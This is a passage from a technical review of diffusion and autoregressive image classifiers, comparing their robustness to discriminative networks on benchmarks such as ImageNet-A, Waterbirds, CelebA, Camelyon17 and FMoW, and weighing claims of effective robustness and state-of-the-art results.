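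Sudakov and colleagues then found that RandAR, an autoregressive model that can predict an image's tokens in any order, did better than diffusion on these shifts. They averaged its log-likelihood over 20 random orders. All the models in their comparison were trained only on ImageNet, at 256 × 256. DINOv2, a strong discriminative baseline, learns features without labels, and a linear classifier then learns the classes from those features. The two corruption columns give results on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage to ordinary test images.

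| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, large | 80.3 | 40.9 | 16.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| DiT, large | 77.1 | 39.3 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 64.2 |
| RandAR, large | 78.0 | 46.3 | 14.5 | 58.9 | 68.7 |
| DINOv2, extra large | 82.7 | 48.6 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 75.4 |
| DiT, extra large | 77.2 | 40.2 | 15.3 | 50.5 | 66.1 |
| RandAR, extra large | 81.3 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 65.2 | 75.1 |

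Diffusion no longer has an advantage on ImageNet-A. The large DiT trails the large ViT in every column, and the extra-large DiT scores less than half as much as DINOv2 on ImageNet-A. The extra-large DiT does beat ResNet-152 on ImageNet-A (15.3% to 6.1%) and ImageNet-Sketch (36.7% to 30.8%), although ResNet-152 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 78.3%. Much of the apparent robustness of diffusion classifiers on the ImageNet family therefore depends on the choice of discriminative baseline.

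The evidence for RandAR's robustness is stronger. The extra-large version beats DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, on ImageNet-Sketch (45.9% against 35.4%) and under Gaussian noise, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. It trails on ImageNet-A and on ObjectNet, where it scores 39.7% against 45.5%. The results where it leads are evidence against the idea that only diffusion training produces robustness.

Sudakov and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging over orders. With one random order, an early version of the large model relied on small parts of an object and scored 67.0% on ImageNet and 28.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. With 20 orders, the evidence covered more of the object's shape, and the scores rose to 76.9% and 40.9%. Changing only the scoring, without retraining the network, raised accuracy by 12.0 points under the shift and by 9.9 points in distribution.

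Better image generators were not always better classifiers. Chen and colleagues reported that, without their fine-tuning, the largest VAR model generated better images than the smallest, but its accuracy on the 100 classes was 65.0%, compared with 83.3% for the smallest. They found that a larger model predicts the finer tokens well even when given the wrong class, so the class affects the likelihood less. RandAR did not have this problem at the sizes tested, and its ImageNet accuracy rose with size from 78.0% to 81.3%.

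### The cost of classifying one image

Diffusion Classifier needs one network evaluation for every combination of class and noise sample, whereas a discriminative network classifies an image in a single evaluation. In the same-data test, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used 250 samples per class, or 250,000 evaluations for an ImageNet image with all 1,000 classes to consider. With the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512, classifying one image on a single consumer graphics card took 18 seconds for the pet breeds and about 1,000 seconds for ImageNet, even with pruning. Using a fast discriminative network to pick the 20 most likely classes first reduced the ImageNet time to 150 seconds and slightly raised accuracy, but the classifier is then no longer purely generative.

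Chen and colleagues found that, even with pruning, the diffusion classifier needed about 415 trillion arithmetic operations per image on their 100-class task. This was almost 25,000 times as many as the ViT-B/16, which needed 17 billion.

Some later methods reduce the number of noise samples. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports that as few as eight noise levels can be enough to maintain accuracy when the same noisy image is used for all classes. *Noise Matters* (2025) optimizes the noise on labeled examples instead of averaging over random draws. On ImageNet with Stable Diffusion and 16 examples per class, this was 3.19 points more accurate than averaging over five random noises and took about 24% of the time, including optimization.

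*Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of classes to try by arranging the ImageNet labels in a tree. It compared broad categories such as animals and vehicles first, then followed only the promising branches. This cut classification time by up to about 60% at similar accuracy. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) modified the network to predict the noise for all classes in one pass, so the computation no longer grew with the number of classes. Accuracy fell, probably because the shared features made the predictions for different classes too similar.

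*Flowing Backwards* (2025) classifies with a class-conditional flow model without looping over the classes. Its method feeds the model an equal mixture of all class inputs, then uses a single gradient computation to find how the likelihood would change if each class had a larger share. It predicts the class with the steepest increase.

The largest reductions in computation have come from replacing diffusion. A-VARC⁺ needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier because it scores a class in one pass and rejects most classes on the coarse tokens alone. It still needs about 275 times as much as the ViT-B/16. Sudakov and colleagues report that RandAR is up to 25 times faster than DiT and more accurate at every running time they tested. Models built to generate images in very few steps have not helped. One of them, MeanFlow, scored 50.3% in Chen and colleagues' 100-class test,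 where DiT scored 86.3% with the same number of noise samples.

Compute is much less of an obstacle on Waterbirds and CelebA. With two classes and 250 noise samples per class, Diffusion Classifier needs 500 evaluations per image, 1/500 as many as on ImageNet.

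## 2024 and 2025: Waterbirds and CelebA

Li and colleagues moved the diffusion classifier from ImageNet to five benchmarks designed to expose shortcuts, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They presented the work at a workshop in 2024 and at ICLR in 2025. The experiments with variational autoencoders left open how a class-conditional model treats a shortcut that fills most of the picture, and Waterbirds is relevant to that question.

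### One protocol for both kinds of classifier

Li and colleagues trained all classifiers from scratch so that differences in pretraining data could not affect the comparison. Their generative classifier was a class-conditional latent diffusion model with 395 million parameters. It works on images compressed from 256 × 256 color pixels to 32 × 32 × 4 numbers. They trained a separate model on each dataset with the default settings for image generation, which use no weight decay or dropout. Training took about three days on one graphics card. With 100 noise samples for each of the two classes, classifying an image takes 200 network evaluations.

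One component, the autoencoder that compresses the images, did come with pretrained weights. So Li and colleagues repeated the tests with a simpler compression, principal component analysis (PCA) on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, fitted to each benchmark's own images.

The discriminative classifiers were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Li and colleagues tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay for each size, 48 combinations in all, and used random crops and flips to reduce overfitting. The discriminative classifiers therefore got much more tuning than the generative one. The diffusion model has about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but the larger ResNets did no better than the smaller ones on Waterbirds.

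Li and colleagues chose among training runs and checkpoints by class-balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on in-distribution validation data. They used no group labels for training or for this choice, because people who deploy a classifier rarely know which shift it will encounter. Many published scores on these benchmarks come from a more permissive protocol. For example, *DDB*, a 2025 method discussed below, is tuned for the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

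### Baselines without group labels

Besides ERM, Li and colleagues tested three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time. It encourages the first to be biased, on the theory that it will misclassify examples where the shortcut fails, and focuses the second's training on those examples. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Yang and colleagues also used as a baseline, trains its two networks one after the other. Both methods use difficult examples as a stand-in for the minority groups.

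The third baseline appears in their results as "RWY/DFR". Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, for cases where some group labels are available. DFR trains a network normally, then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Without group labels, it can only balance the classes, which makes it equivalent to a simpler method called RWY. The scores for this baseline therefore measure class-balanced training, not how well DFR does with group labels.

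Balancing the classes has a large effect on CelebA. The training set contains 48 men who are not blond for every blond man, so an exact model of the training data classifies a man as blond only if the evidence from his hair is stronger than 48 to 1. With equal class shares, that threshold falls to about 8 to 1. The diffusion classifier also assumes equal class shares, so class-balanced training is a fairer discriminative counterpart to it on CelebA than ERM is.

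### The scores

| Classifier | Waterbirds, in distribution | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, in distribution | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.8 | 32.2 | 92.4 | 50.5 |
| LfF | 86.4 | 28.9 | 90.8 | 34.0 |
| JTT | 88.1 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 42.1 |
| Class-balanced training (RWY/DFR) | 90.8 | 31.6 | 94.1 | 68.9 |
| Diffusion classifier | 96.8 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion classifier, PCA compression | 93.8 | 61.7 | 91.3 | 71.1 |

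The CelebA in-distribution scores are probably class-balanced accuracies, because class-balanced training scores higher than ERM. That would be surprising for ordinary accuracy, since 85% of the people in the dataset are not blond. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 95.7% average accuracy for an ERM network trained from scratch on CelebA, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. That average is not comparable with a class-balanced accuracy, but worst-group accuracies can be compared across the papers.

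LfF and JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA and made little difference on Waterbirds. This is consistent with other results for these methods when they have no group labels for tuning. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, collected published CelebA scores for both settings. JTT scored 81.1% on the worst group with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them, while LfF scored 77.2% and 24.4%. The scores without group labels are close to or below those Li and colleagues found.

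### Waterbirds: a better classifier of birds

On Waterbirds, the diffusion classifier beat ERM by 47 points on the worst group and by 8 points in distribution. Sampling error can't explain the worst-group gap, because every group in the test set has at least 642 images, which keeps the standard error of each worst-group score below 2 points. The assumption of equal class shares can't explain it either, because class-balanced training scored no better than ERM.

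The ERM baseline does not seem unusually weak. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) reports 4.5% for ERM and 10.8% for JTT under similar conditions. JTT rose to 49.9% when group labels were available for validation, still about 30 points below the diffusion classifier.

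Because 95% of each class appears on its usual background, a classifier that ignored the bird and always recognized the background correctly would score 95% in distribution and 0% on the worst group. All four discriminative classifiers scored below 95% in distribution, so they were poor at recognizing even the bird-background combinations that dominate the training set, and shortcut reliance was only part of their problem. The diffusion classifier scored 96.8%, higher than the background alone would allow. With PCA compression it did not exceed 95%, although its worst-group accuracy was still almost twice that of ERM.

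DFR with group labels can show how much a network has learned about the birds, because it retrains the last layer on data where the background doesn't predict the class. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to their ResNet-50 trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy rose from 6.9% to 53.9%, but average accuracy fell to 62.6%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the network had apparently learned very little about birds from the 4,795 training images.

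Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of birds, changes this. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. It scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain gray. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no correlation between bird and background scored 94.7% on the gray-background images. The first network could recognize the birds almost as well as the second, but it gave the original background too much weight when it was present.

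When models are trained from scratch, Waterbirds largely tests whether they can learn to recognize birds from a few thousand pictures. The diffusion model did this far better than the ResNets. This result is consistent with the argument that a generative objective keeps supplying a training signal, but also with the simpler explanation that the ResNets overfitted a small dataset.

Li and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They plotted worst-group accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for many training runs and concluded that the diffusion classifier lies on the same trend line as the discriminative models. Its advantage on the worst group is therefore about as large as its higher in-distribution accuracy predicts, which means it has no effective robustness on Waterbirds as Taori and colleagues define the term.

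The trend line is uncertain at that point, however, because it has to extend about six points beyond the baselines to reach the diffusion classifier. The best discriminative baseline in the table reached 90.8% in distribution, and since Li and colleagues selected for in-distribution accuracy, few of their other runs can have gone much higher. Pretrained ResNets in other studies do reach the diffusion classifier's range. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, and Kirichenko and colleagues' main ERM baseline had 98.1% and 74.9%. Compared with these networks, the diffusion classifier's worst-group accuracy of 79.4% looks slightly better than expected, but the studies may have computed the averages differently.

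The title *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* is also somewhat stronger than the Waterbirds scores support, since the diffusion classifier's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points below its in-distribution accuracy. Even a model that matched the training distribution exactly would have some gap, because it should rely on the background when the bird is hard to make out. It is unclear how much of the 17 points this explains without a diffusion model trained on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the birds.

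### CelebA: a lead of one photograph

On CelebA, the diffusion classifier scored 69.4% on the worst group and class-balanced training scored 68.9%. If the worst group is blond men, as it usually is on CelebA, the diffusion classifier got one more photograph right, 125 versus 124 of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set.

The standard error of a score of 69.4% on 180 photographs is

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 180) ≈ 0.034,

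or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 63% to 76%. Both classifiers saw the same photographs, so the error of the difference depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on only 20 photographs, the standard error of the difference would still be about 2.5 points, five times the observed lead. The PCA version's 71.1% corresponds to 128 correct answers, and its lead of four photographs is also well within the range of chance. These calculations leave out the variation between training runs, which would widen the intervals.

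The diffusion classifier leads ERM by about 19 points, or 34 photographs, which is unlikely to be chance. But class-balanced training gained 18 points over ERM without any generative model. The simplest explanation for most of the diffusion classifier's lead is that, like the class-balanced model, it has no initial bias toward "not blond".

Class-balanced training was also 2.9 points more accurate in distribution. Judging by the table alone, it produces the better classifier for CelebA, since it does as well on blond men and better on everyone else. That classifier also needs one network evaluation per photograph instead of 200.

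### The trend line on CelebA

Li and colleagues base their CelebA claim mainly on the trend plot. They argue that comparing only the best model of each kind is one-dimensional, and that the trend is a better guide to which approach will do well as models improve. On CelebA, the diffusion classifier lies clearly above the trend for discriminative models, so they conclude that it has effective robustness.

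A straight line fitted to the four discriminative classifiers in the table passes within 2.5 points of each. Along it, worst-group accuracy rises by about 11 points for each point of in-distribution accuracy. For a classifier with 91.2% in-distribution accuracy, the line predicts a worst-group accuracy of about 37%. The diffusion classifier scored 69.4%, which is 32 points higher. Four models are too few to determine a line well, but with a difference this large, sampling error among 180 photographs is no longer the main concern.

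Each discriminative point in the plot is a separate training run, but the diffusion points are all checkpoints of a single run with default settings. These checkpoints share their starting weights and most of their training. If that run happened to do well on blond men, many of its checkpoints would too, so a series of them above the line is closer to one observation than to many. The PCA version is a partial check because it came from a separate run with a different compression. It lies about 33 points above the same line, which makes a lucky run an unlikely explanation.

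The decision threshold is harder to rule out. A classifier that predicts "blond" too rarely loses both accuracy on blond men and class-balanced accuracy. Lowering its threshold at first improves both scores, which could by itself produce a rising line like the one through ERM and class-balanced training. If the threshold falls too far, accuracy on blond men keeps rising while class-balanced accuracy starts to drop, and the classifier ends up above the line. The diffusion classifier fits this pattern, since its accuracy on blond men is the same as that of class-balanced training but its in-distribution accuracy is lower.

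The method does not prevent such a tilt. The equally weighted error is not a true log-likelihood, so choosing the class with the lower error need not give the right threshold for equal class shares. Accuracy on each of the four groups would help show whether there is a tilt, since a classifier biased toward "blond" should do unusually well on blond women and badly on women who are not blond. Of these, Li and colleagues report only the worst group's accuracy. A more direct test would be to vary the threshold of both classifiers and compare the resulting curves.

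Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained from scratch on CelebA, scored 39.8% on the worst group. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data, raised that score to 85.0% and lowered average accuracy from 95.7% to 87.6%. Unlike on Waterbirds, ordinary training had taught the network the core feature, but the last layer used it poorly. This also suggests why the diffusion classifier's advantage is so much smaller on CelebA. With 162,770 training photographs and hair color as the core feature, a discriminative network learns that feature despite the shortcut.

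As further evidence of what the diffusion model learned, Li and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise at successive checkpoints of the CelebA model. The final image for "blond" showed a man, which they take as a sign that the model had come to associate hair color less with gender. A few images from one starting point are weak evidence of how often the model generates blond men. A large sample could be compared with an exact model, in which men would make up 5.7% of the images generated for "blond". Li and colleagues also note that a model can generate a feature without relying on it to classify. Image quality was generally a poor guide to accuracy. The classifier had already reached a class-balanced accuracy of 90% when its images still had obvious defects. The model's loss on validation images tracked accuracy much better. On Waterbirds, that loss eventually rose again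 as the model overfitted, and accuracy fell.

### A pretrained ResNet on CelebA

Li and colleagues also ran what they call an unfair comparison, which favored the discriminative classifier. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled photographs, fine-tuned it on CelebA, and compared it with their diffusion classifier, which was trained from scratch. Pretraining helped, but the ResNet remained well below the diffusion classifier's trend.

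This supports the CelebA result, but ImageNet pretraining helps less on CelebA than on Waterbirds. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 39.8% to 46.9% on CelebA and from 6.9% to 74.9% on Waterbirds. A network can learn a great deal about birds from ImageNet, which has no classes for hair color. Li and colleagues did not run the same test on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ERM network would probably have come close to their 79.4%.

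Other studies suggest that features matter more than special training methods on Waterbirds. *You only need a good embeddings extractor to fix spurious correlations* (2022) froze a large pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs with ERM. Without group labels, this achieved state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at the time. ERM's performance can also vary widely with the choice of features. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of various networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%.

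### Where "state-of-the-art" holds

The conference paper's abstract calls the results on all five benchmarks "state-of-the-art", and the workshop version makes nearly the same claim. Neither abstract mentions that the comparison covers only models trained from scratch without group labels. Most published work on Waterbirds and CelebA starts from ImageNet weights, and much of it also uses group labels.

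Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, is the most demanding of these methods. It needs a group label for every training image and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced JTT, treats Group DRO as an upper bound on what to expect from methods without such labels. DFR needs far fewer group labels. According to Luo and colleagues, a group-balanced set drawn from the validation data has 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA.

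More recent methods use diffusion models to generate training data for a discriminative classifier. *DDB* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to create images that break the link between label and shortcut, then trains a pretrained ResNet-50 with them. Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, is meant for cases without group labels:

1. Group the training images of each class by similarity, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Most of the resulting clusters correspond to one background or one gender.
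2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion to generate images of each cluster.
3. Generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from rare clusters, and train a pretrained ResNet-50 on the real and generated images together.
4. Retrain the last layer, as in DFR, on a generated set that represents the clusters equally.

The generated training images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer then raised it to 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

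The table below compares worst-group accuracies by the pretraining and group labels each method used. "Validation" means the method used group labels only from the validation set, either to choose settings or to train the last layer.

| Classifier | Pretraining | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 6.9 | 39.8 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
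| Diffusion classifier | Autoencoder only | None | 79.4 | 69.4 | Li and colleagues |
| DFR | None | Validation | 53.9 | 85.0 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ERM | ImageNet | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| SAGE | ImageNet, CLIP, Stable Diffusion | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | Luo and colleagues |
| JTT | ImageNet | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| DFR | ImageNet | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
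| DDB | ImageNet, Stable Diffusion | Validation | 93.0 | 85.8 | Luo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | ImageNet | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. For example, Luo and colleagues list 89.9% instead of 91.4% for Group DRO on Waterbirds. Some CelebA scores outside this table come from a different training set, and *HSFM* (2026) describes training on a version with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Results are noisy even with group labels for validation, because the CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men, according to *ExMap* (2024).

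Among models trained from scratch, the diffusion classifier has by far the highest score on Waterbirds, 25 points above DFR, even though DFR used group labels. On CelebA, DFR beats it by almost 16 points, so the claim to be state-of-the-art there holds only if methods that use group labels or pretraining are excluded. Even then, the diffusion classifier leads class-balanced training by only a single photograph.

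The diffusion classifier scores lower on both datasets than methods that start from pretrained networks, even those that use no group labels. SAGE scores 10 points higher on Waterbirds and 16 points higher on CelebA. MaskTune, an older method that hides the parts of an image a network relies on most and then continues training, reached 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA in Luo and colleagues' comparison. These methods benefit from pretraining images that Li and colleagues deliberately withheld from their models, so the higher scores are not evidence that discriminative training is better on equal data. But someone who needs a classifier for such a task and can use pretrained networks has better options than the diffusion classifier.

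A pretrained diffusion model might close this gap, but Li and colleagues did not test one on either dataset. The nearest evidence, from *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026), is discouraging. They compared Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier without further training, with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that has the same text encoder. They tested both on 20 classes from ImageNet-B, which shows objects with their original backgrounds and with altered ones, including some whose color or texture conflicts with the object. Changing the background reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's.

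Fathi and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier relies heavily on backgrounds. A likely reason is that its score sums the prediction error over the whole image, where the background often covers more area than the object. The Waterbirds model uses the same kind of score, but it was trained on images where 5% of each class had the "wrong" background, and it only had to tell two classes apart. Its 79.4% is therefore evidence about a class-conditional model trained on that dataset, not about text-to-image models used as classifiers.

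## 2024 to 2026: new hospitals, later years and unseen subclasses

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known shortcut, and every combination of shortcut and label occurs in the training data. In practice, people can rarely list in advance the features that will fail. A hospital that adopts another hospital's tumor classifier may use a different stain, scanner and way of preparing tissue, and any of these could mislead the classifier. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the diffusion classifier on slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), satellite images from later years (FMoW), and familiar classes with unseen subclasses (Living-17 and Entity-30).

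The argument that exact generative and discriminative models agree is less useful here. A waterbird on land is rare in the Waterbirds training set, but it does occur, so the training distribution implies a definite probability for each label. A slide with a stain that no training hospital used has almost no probability under either class. The training data therefore hardly constrain the two likelihoods that a generative classifier compares, or the output of a discriminative classifier. Any difference between the two classifiers on such slides comes from how the networks extrapolate.

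### Camelyon17: slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17, one of the ten WILDS datasets, consists of small image patches from breast cancer tissue samples at five hospitals. The label records whether the central 32 × 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumor tissue (*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, 2021). *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 302,436 training patches from three hospitals, 34,904 validation patches from a fourth and 85,054 test patches from a fifth. Li and colleagues tuned their models only on in-distribution data, so the fourth hospital's patches did not affect their choices.

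According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the shift comes largely from differences in staining and imaging. Pathologists dye tissue to make its cells visible, and the colors vary between laboratories. Even if every training hospital supplied as many tumor patches as healthy ones, so that the stain did not predict the label by itself, a network could still learn to recognize tumors by the shade those hospitals' dyes give them. It would then make mistakes at a hospital where tumors have a different shade.

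The table shows the scores on Camelyon17 and FMoW, with the same baselines as on Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Classifier | Camelyon17, in distribution | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, in distribution | FMoW, later years, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 78.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| LfF | 90.5 | 66.3 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| JTT | 88.1 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 31.8 |
| Class-balanced training (RWY/DFR) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 39.3 | 26.1 |
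| Diffusion classifier | 98.3 | 90.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |

At the new hospital, the diffusion classifier beat ERM by 12.5 points. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower there than in distribution, while ERM's was 16.9 points lower. Class-balanced training scored the same as ERM, presumably because the two classes are already about equal in size. LfF and JTT scored about 12 points below ERM. Their focus on difficult training examples can't help much here, because no patch from the three training hospitals shows how a fifth hospital's stain would mislead the network. Koh and colleagues had also found that methods designed for such shifts did no better than ERM on this dataset.

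A lead of 12.5 points is weaker evidence on Camelyon17 than it would be on most datasets, because accuracy there varies unusually widely between training runs. Koh and colleagues trained the same ERM model with ten random seeds. Accuracy was consistent on patches from the training hospitals, but at the test hospital it had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the diffusion classifier varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two models has a standard deviation of 6.4 × √2, or about 9 points. The observed lead is then 1.4 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

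The large test set does not reduce this kind of noise. Its 85,054 patches keep the sampling error to about 0.1 points, or somewhat more because patches from the same slide resemble one another. But they all come from one hospital, so they are weak evidence about how either classifier would do at another. A second diffusion model, with PCA compression, scored 93.8%, which makes a lucky run less likely. However, a larger diffusion model did worse at the new hospital than a smaller one.

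The noise also makes effective robustness hard to define. *Accuracy on the Line* is named for the strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but it reports no precise linear trend on Camelyon17. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the test hospital, and the scatter remained after averaging each model's score over ten training runs. Li and colleagues fit a line to their discriminative models, but they call their Camelyon17 results noisy and list the dataset only as "potentially" above the trend.

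Some discriminative networks therefore do as well as the diffusion classifier at the new hospital, or better. Koh and colleagues point out that researchers can't reliably identify these networks from the training or validation data. They ask for results from ten seeds on Camelyon17, instead of the three they require for other datasets. By that standard, one run of the main diffusion model and one with a different compression are too few to establish the size of the diffusion classifier's advantage.

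Random cropping may also have handicapped the baselines. Li and colleagues trained them on random crops, but on Camelyon17 only the center of a patch determines the label. A crop can move that region to the edge or remove it, so the label may no longer match what the network sees. Randomly changing colors would suit this shift better, and pathologists also have methods for standardizing stain colors across images. But choosing these remedies requires knowing that the stain will change, and the protocol excluded such knowledge.

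### FMoW: later years and the worst region

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Each image is labeled with a year and one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania. The 76,863 training images cover 11 years, and the 22,108 test images come from two later years. The shifted score is the classifier's test accuracy in the region where it does worst. This score reflects both a domain shift over time and a subpopulation shift across regions, but not how much each contributes.

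Nobody has identified a single shortcut in FMoW. A network might associate a category with the roofs, vegetation or street layout of the regions that supply most of its training images. New construction could also change what a category looks like, which would lower the accuracy of even a network that ignores every shortcut.

The diffusion classifier was 11.7 points more accurate than ERM in distribution and 8.3 points more accurate in the worst region. Its accuracy therefore fell slightly more between the two, by 27.0 points compared with 23.6 for ERM. In the worst region, it beat JTT, the best baseline there, by 4.0 points but still misclassified 64% of the images.

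Li and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier follows the same trend as the discriminative models on FMoW, and the scores in the table fit this conclusion. On a straight line through the four discriminative classifiers, worst-region accuracy rises by about a third of a point for each point of in-distribution accuracy. At the diffusion classifier's in-distribution accuracy of 62.8%, the line predicts about 34% in the worst region, less than two points below the actual score. A difference this small is no evidence of effective robustness, because the line has to extend more than ten points beyond the best baseline to reach the diffusion classifier.

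An improvement along the trend is still useful, because users would benefit from the diffusion classifier's better results on both ordinary satellite images and later ones from the worst region. The classifier needs more computation here than on the two-class datasets. For each image, it tries all 62 categories with 100 noise samples each, then the five best with another 400 each. This takes 8,200 network evaluations, compared with 200 on Waterbirds and one for a ResNet.

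### Living-17 and Entity-30: unseen subclasses

Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry created the BREEDS benchmarks in 2020 by merging ImageNet categories into broader classes. Living-17 has 17 classes of animals, and Entity-30 has 30 classes. The training and test sets contain different subclasses of each class. For example, a classifier might train on brown and black bears and then have to recognize polar bears as bears.

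The BREEDS paper calls this a subpopulation shift. By Koh and colleagues' definition, it is closer to a domain shift, because the test subclasses never occur in training. Any feature that the training subclasses share but the test subclasses lack, such as dark fur in the bear example, acts as a shortcut.

There is no obvious reason why a generative classifier should do better on unseen subclasses. A model trained only on dark bears should assign white fur a very low probability under the bear class, and it may assign a polar bear a higher probability under another class that includes white animals. It would classify the polar bear correctly only if the evidence from the body, head and paws outweighed the evidence from the fur.

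Li and colleagues trained a diffusion classifier from scratch on each of two datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30. Both classifiers were more accurate on the unseen subclasses than discriminative models with the same in-distribution accuracy, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

The discriminative scores in this comparison come from the BREEDS paper, which covers models with various architectures and augmentations, as well as models trained on images with small changes designed to fool the network (adversarial training). Some of these methods are meant to improve robustness, which makes the comparison more demanding in that respect. But the borrowed scores do not come from the common training and tuning procedure that Li and colleagues used on their five main benchmarks. Adversarial training also typically lowers ordinary accuracy, so the models at the low end of the trend may differ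 in kind from those at the high end. On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier's apparent advantage depended heavily on the choice of baselines, and the same could be true here. The large effect on Entity-30 is more likely to persist with different baselines than the small one on Living-17.

### Medical images with a planted shortcut

The hospitals in Camelyon17 differ in many ways at once, so researchers cannot easily tell which feature a network wrongly relied on. Synthetic images avoid this problem because their makers choose the shortcut. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms used synthetic brain images in an initial investigation of shortcut learning in a diffusion classifier, published in SPIE's *Medical Imaging 2025*.

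*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* describes one tool for making such images, called SimBA. It works in these steps:

1. Start from a template, a magnetic resonance image that shows an average brain.
2. Compute the deformations that align real brain scans with the template, and fit a PCA model that can generate new deformations of the same kind.
3. Deform the whole template to create the anatomy of one simulated person.
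4. Add a local deformation to represent the disease, another to represent the bias, or both. The user decides which images receive each.
5. Repeat this many times to build a dataset.

A test set in which the bias is equally common among sick and healthy people can show how much a classifier relies on that bias.

An exact model would diagnose a pronounced disease correctly with or without the bias. For a mild disease that looks much like normal variation, it would often follow the bias. An experiment can separate these cases by varying the strength of the disease effect. Any accurate model of the training data would make errors on mild cases, but errors on pronounced cases would be evidence of shortcut learning.

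Other work on medical diffusion classifiers measures ordinary accuracy. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, for example, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) split chest X-rays and skin lesion images at random into training and test sets.

### Above the trend or along it

The next table compares the diffusion classifier with ERM on the four main image benchmarks. The last column shows where Li and colleagues place the diffusion classifier relative to the discriminative trend.

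| Dataset | Lead in distribution | Lead under the shift | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | +11.7 | +8.3 | Along the trend |
| Waterbirds | +8.0 | +47.2 | Along the trend |
| Camelyon17 | +3.1 | +12.5 | Possibly above |
| CelebA | −1.2 | +18.9 | Above |

The diffusion classifier's in-distribution lead is at least 8 points on the datasets where the classifier follows the trend and at most about 3 points on those where it rises above the trend or may do so. The type of shift does not separate the two groups, since Waterbirds and CelebA are both subpopulation shifts. The size of the gain does not separate them either, because the largest gain, on Waterbirds, lies along the trend.

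Part of this pattern follows from the definition of effective robustness, because a classifier that scores much higher in distribution also needs a higher score under the shift to be above the line.

Another, more substantive reason is probably that the discriminative networks had not learned the task well even in distribution on Waterbirds and FMoW. ERM misclassified almost half of the in-distribution FMoW images. A model that learns more about birds or land use improves on both test sets, and the trend line already includes the usual benefit.

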